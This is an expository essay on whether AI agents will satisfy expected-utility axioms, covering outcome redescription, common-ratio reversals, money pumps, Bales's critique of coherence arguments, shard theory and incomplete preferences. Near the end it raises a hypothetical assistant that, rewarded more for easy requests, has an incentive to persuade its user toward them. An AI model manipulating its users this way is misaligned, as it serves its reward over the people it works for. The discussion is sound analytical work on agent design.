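Counting the rejected option as part of the outcome can make almost any choices look coherent. Koch and colleagues give an example with three gambles, each with three equally likely payoffs. Gamble A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. An agent that only wants to do better than the rejected option prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because the preferred gamble pays more with probability 5/9 each time. These preferences form a cycle over the gambles, but not over outcomes that include the rejected gamble, because each comparison involves a different pair. A trader could still charge the agent a small fee for each swap and lead it round the cycle indefinitely.

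Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find that redescribing outcomes often saves an axiom only by making it inapplicable. They quote Howard Raiffa's complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Redescriptions are also often incomplete. In Allais's example, an analyst can easily label one outcome "nothing, with regret" and forget that someone who took the sure amount may regret missing the larger prize.

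Baccelli and Mongin propose developing each redescription into a full theory and checking whether it both predicts the choices and preserves the axiom. They apply this test to Allais's example, where the axiom is the sure-thing principle. Theories that compare the options' payoffs draw by draw preserve the principle but don't predict the reversal. A regret theory can predict the reversal if each option has its own independent draw, but then it violates the principle.

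Disappointment theories have the same problem. They compare a payoff with the average payoff of the chosen gamble instead of with the rejected option. Suppose an agent's utility is the money it receives, minus half of any shortfall below that average. It values the 80% chance of 4,000 at 2,880, so it takes the sure 3,000. At low odds, it values the 3,000 option at 469 and the 4,000 option at 480, so its preference reverses, even with a shared draw. But winning nothing then counts as a different outcome in gambles with different averages, so mixing a gamble with something else changes its outcomes and leaves the independence axiom little to constrain.

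The philosopher Schwarz would prefer to keep the expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function. He notes that Pettigrew has recast risk-weighted expected utility in this way. Redescribing a trained agent this way would explain the reversal only if the outcomes and the form of the utility function were fixed beforehand and the redescription also predicted new choices.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding when two outcomes are different. Baccelli and Mongin think the most defensible rule treats outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other, although they doubt that questioning people could establish such a preference in Allais's example. For an artificial agent, the fee test above is a more direct way to check for one.

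### Evidence for a stable violation

If the reversal persists with more training, a larger network, prompt and reliable rewards, and a shared draw, the most likely explanation is a stable violation of independence. The tester should then compare how well generalised models and expected utility predict held-out choices.

The reversal may still appear only for some amounts and probabilities. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their majority test to data from McGranaghan and colleagues, they found the common-ratio effect in 10% of cases and the opposite effect in another 10%. They attribute the low rate partly to the choice of payoffs and probabilities. A tester who finds one reversal should therefore check which amounts and probabilities produce it before concluding that the agent generally prefers certainty.

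### The exploitation argument

A stable reversal can cost an agent money. Suppose the agent owns a ticket that has a 25% chance of surviving a first draw and then pays 3,000 for certain. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the 3,000 with an 80% chance of 4,000, for a fee of 10. The agent accepts because it prefers the resulting 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If the ticket survives the draw, the trader offers to change the 80% chance of 4,000 back into a sure 3,000 for another 10. The agent accepts again because it now prefers the sure amount. Compared with keeping its original ticket, the agent is 10 worse off if the ticket fails the draw and 20 worse off if it survives.

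Some researchers have concluded from examples like this that advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the argument in three premises and rejects all of them:

- *Exploitability*: an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss.
- *Avoidance*: advanced AI won't be exploitable in this way.
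- *Informativeness*: knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

Exploitability and avoidance together imply that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms and therefore behave as if it maximises expected utility. This conclusion is useful only if informativeness also holds.

Bales's main objection to the exploitability argument is that an agent can violate the continuity axiom without accepting a guaranteed loss. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small. This may be unwise, but the disaster might have happened if the agent hadn't paid.

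The completeness axiom is more controversial. Suppose an agent prefers A⁺ to A but can't rank either against B. It might swap A⁺ for B, and then B for A, which leaves it worse off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes Thornley's reply that an agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A⁺ it would refuse to swap B for A. Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for completeness still succeeds when the aim is only to model an agent's behaviour, not to establish how it makes decisions.

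The agent with the ticket can also protect itself by choosing a complete plan before the first draw and sticking to it. It would pay for the 80% chance of 4,000 and then refuse to change it back. This agent still violates independence, but the trader can't make it pay to end up where it started. However, it must turn down a sure 3,000 that it would have taken if offered it without the earlier draw. Some critics of expected utility defend this behaviour. They argue that the usual case for independence rests on a false assumption, that an agent should stop caring about possibilities once it learns that they didn't happen.

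The argument that AI agents will avoid exploitable behaviour is that developers will work hard to make AI competent, and exploitable agents are less competent. Bales replies that satisfying the expected-utility axioms has limited benefits. To exploit an agent, someone must know its preferences and be able to offer the right trades. Such a person could often use false information or threats instead, which also work on expected-utility maximisers. Company boards can have cyclical preferences because they decide by majority vote, but many companies succeed.

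Making an AI satisfy the axioms also takes effort that developers could use to make it better at its work, and calculating expected utilities exactly is infeasible in a detailed model of the world. Bales therefore expects only some pressure towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations that an agent meets often or where others are likely to exploit it. Researchers could test this by training agents against traders who make the two offers above. If Bales is right, the agents should learn to avoid the loss in those trades but might still reverse in one-off gambles.

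Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing only that an AI maximises expected utility doesn't help predict what it will do. Bales suggests restricting the utility functions to those an AI could plausibly have, for example by studying current training methods or assuming that simple functions are more likely. Much of the predictive power would then come from these restrictions rather than the axioms.

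### Whether training selects for maximisers

Whether departures vanish as agents become more capable depends on their cause. Errors due to undertraining should shrink. Departures caused by rules carried over from earlier conditions should also become less common if capable agents are better at noticing that conditions have changed. But a more capable agent would respond more accurately to a real payment delay, so a reversal caused by the delay would persist. If the training objective itself violates independence, as one with a variance penalty does, a better-trained agent should violate it more reliably.

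Contributors to online AI safety forums disagree about whether training favours expected-utility maximisers. Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning strengthens particular actions in particular situations, so it could produce a collection of influences on behaviour, sometimes called "shards", that become active in different contexts. One shard might influence an agent's behaviour near food and another near strangers, and the agent might have no fixed ranking of outcomes. The sceptics also point out that people are highly capable without maximising expected utility.

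Defenders reply that influences can vary with context and still together produce coherent choices. A habit of checking for consistency could be one of these influences, since training would reward an agent for not wasting resources. They also argue that the sceptics have to explain why the usual arguments for maximising expected utility fail. If those arguments fail, the sceptics don't need shard theory.

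The answer may depend on whether different contexts share resources. Suppose an agent pays 10 to swap X for Y in one task and 10 to swap Y for X in another. If both tasks draw on the same budget, the agent loses 20 and ends up where it started, so training should discourage the pattern. If each task has its own budget and reward, both swaps might be worthwhile, and nothing in training would favour making the preferences agree. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical agents, some with a shared budget and some with separate budgets, and then giving them the same choices.

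Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a fully rational agent need not maximise expected utility. They think it can leave some options unranked, as long as its preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent ranking. They also cite work by Camara showing that, for many utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. An agent with such a function must either maximise it only approximately or satisfy the axioms with choices that may be far from the best.

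They also see advantages in AI tools that have consistent preferences within each task but not across tasks. Suppose an assistant earns a reward of 10 for completing an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and maximises the total. It then has an incentive to persuade its user to make easy requests. An assistant with no preference between the two kinds of request would lack this incentive.

This defence of incomplete preferences doesn't justify the common-ratio reversal, because an agent with incomplete preferences can still satisfy independence wherever it has a preference. But if the agent can't rank the options in either pair, its two choices may be arbitrary. The small-improvement test could help to detect this.
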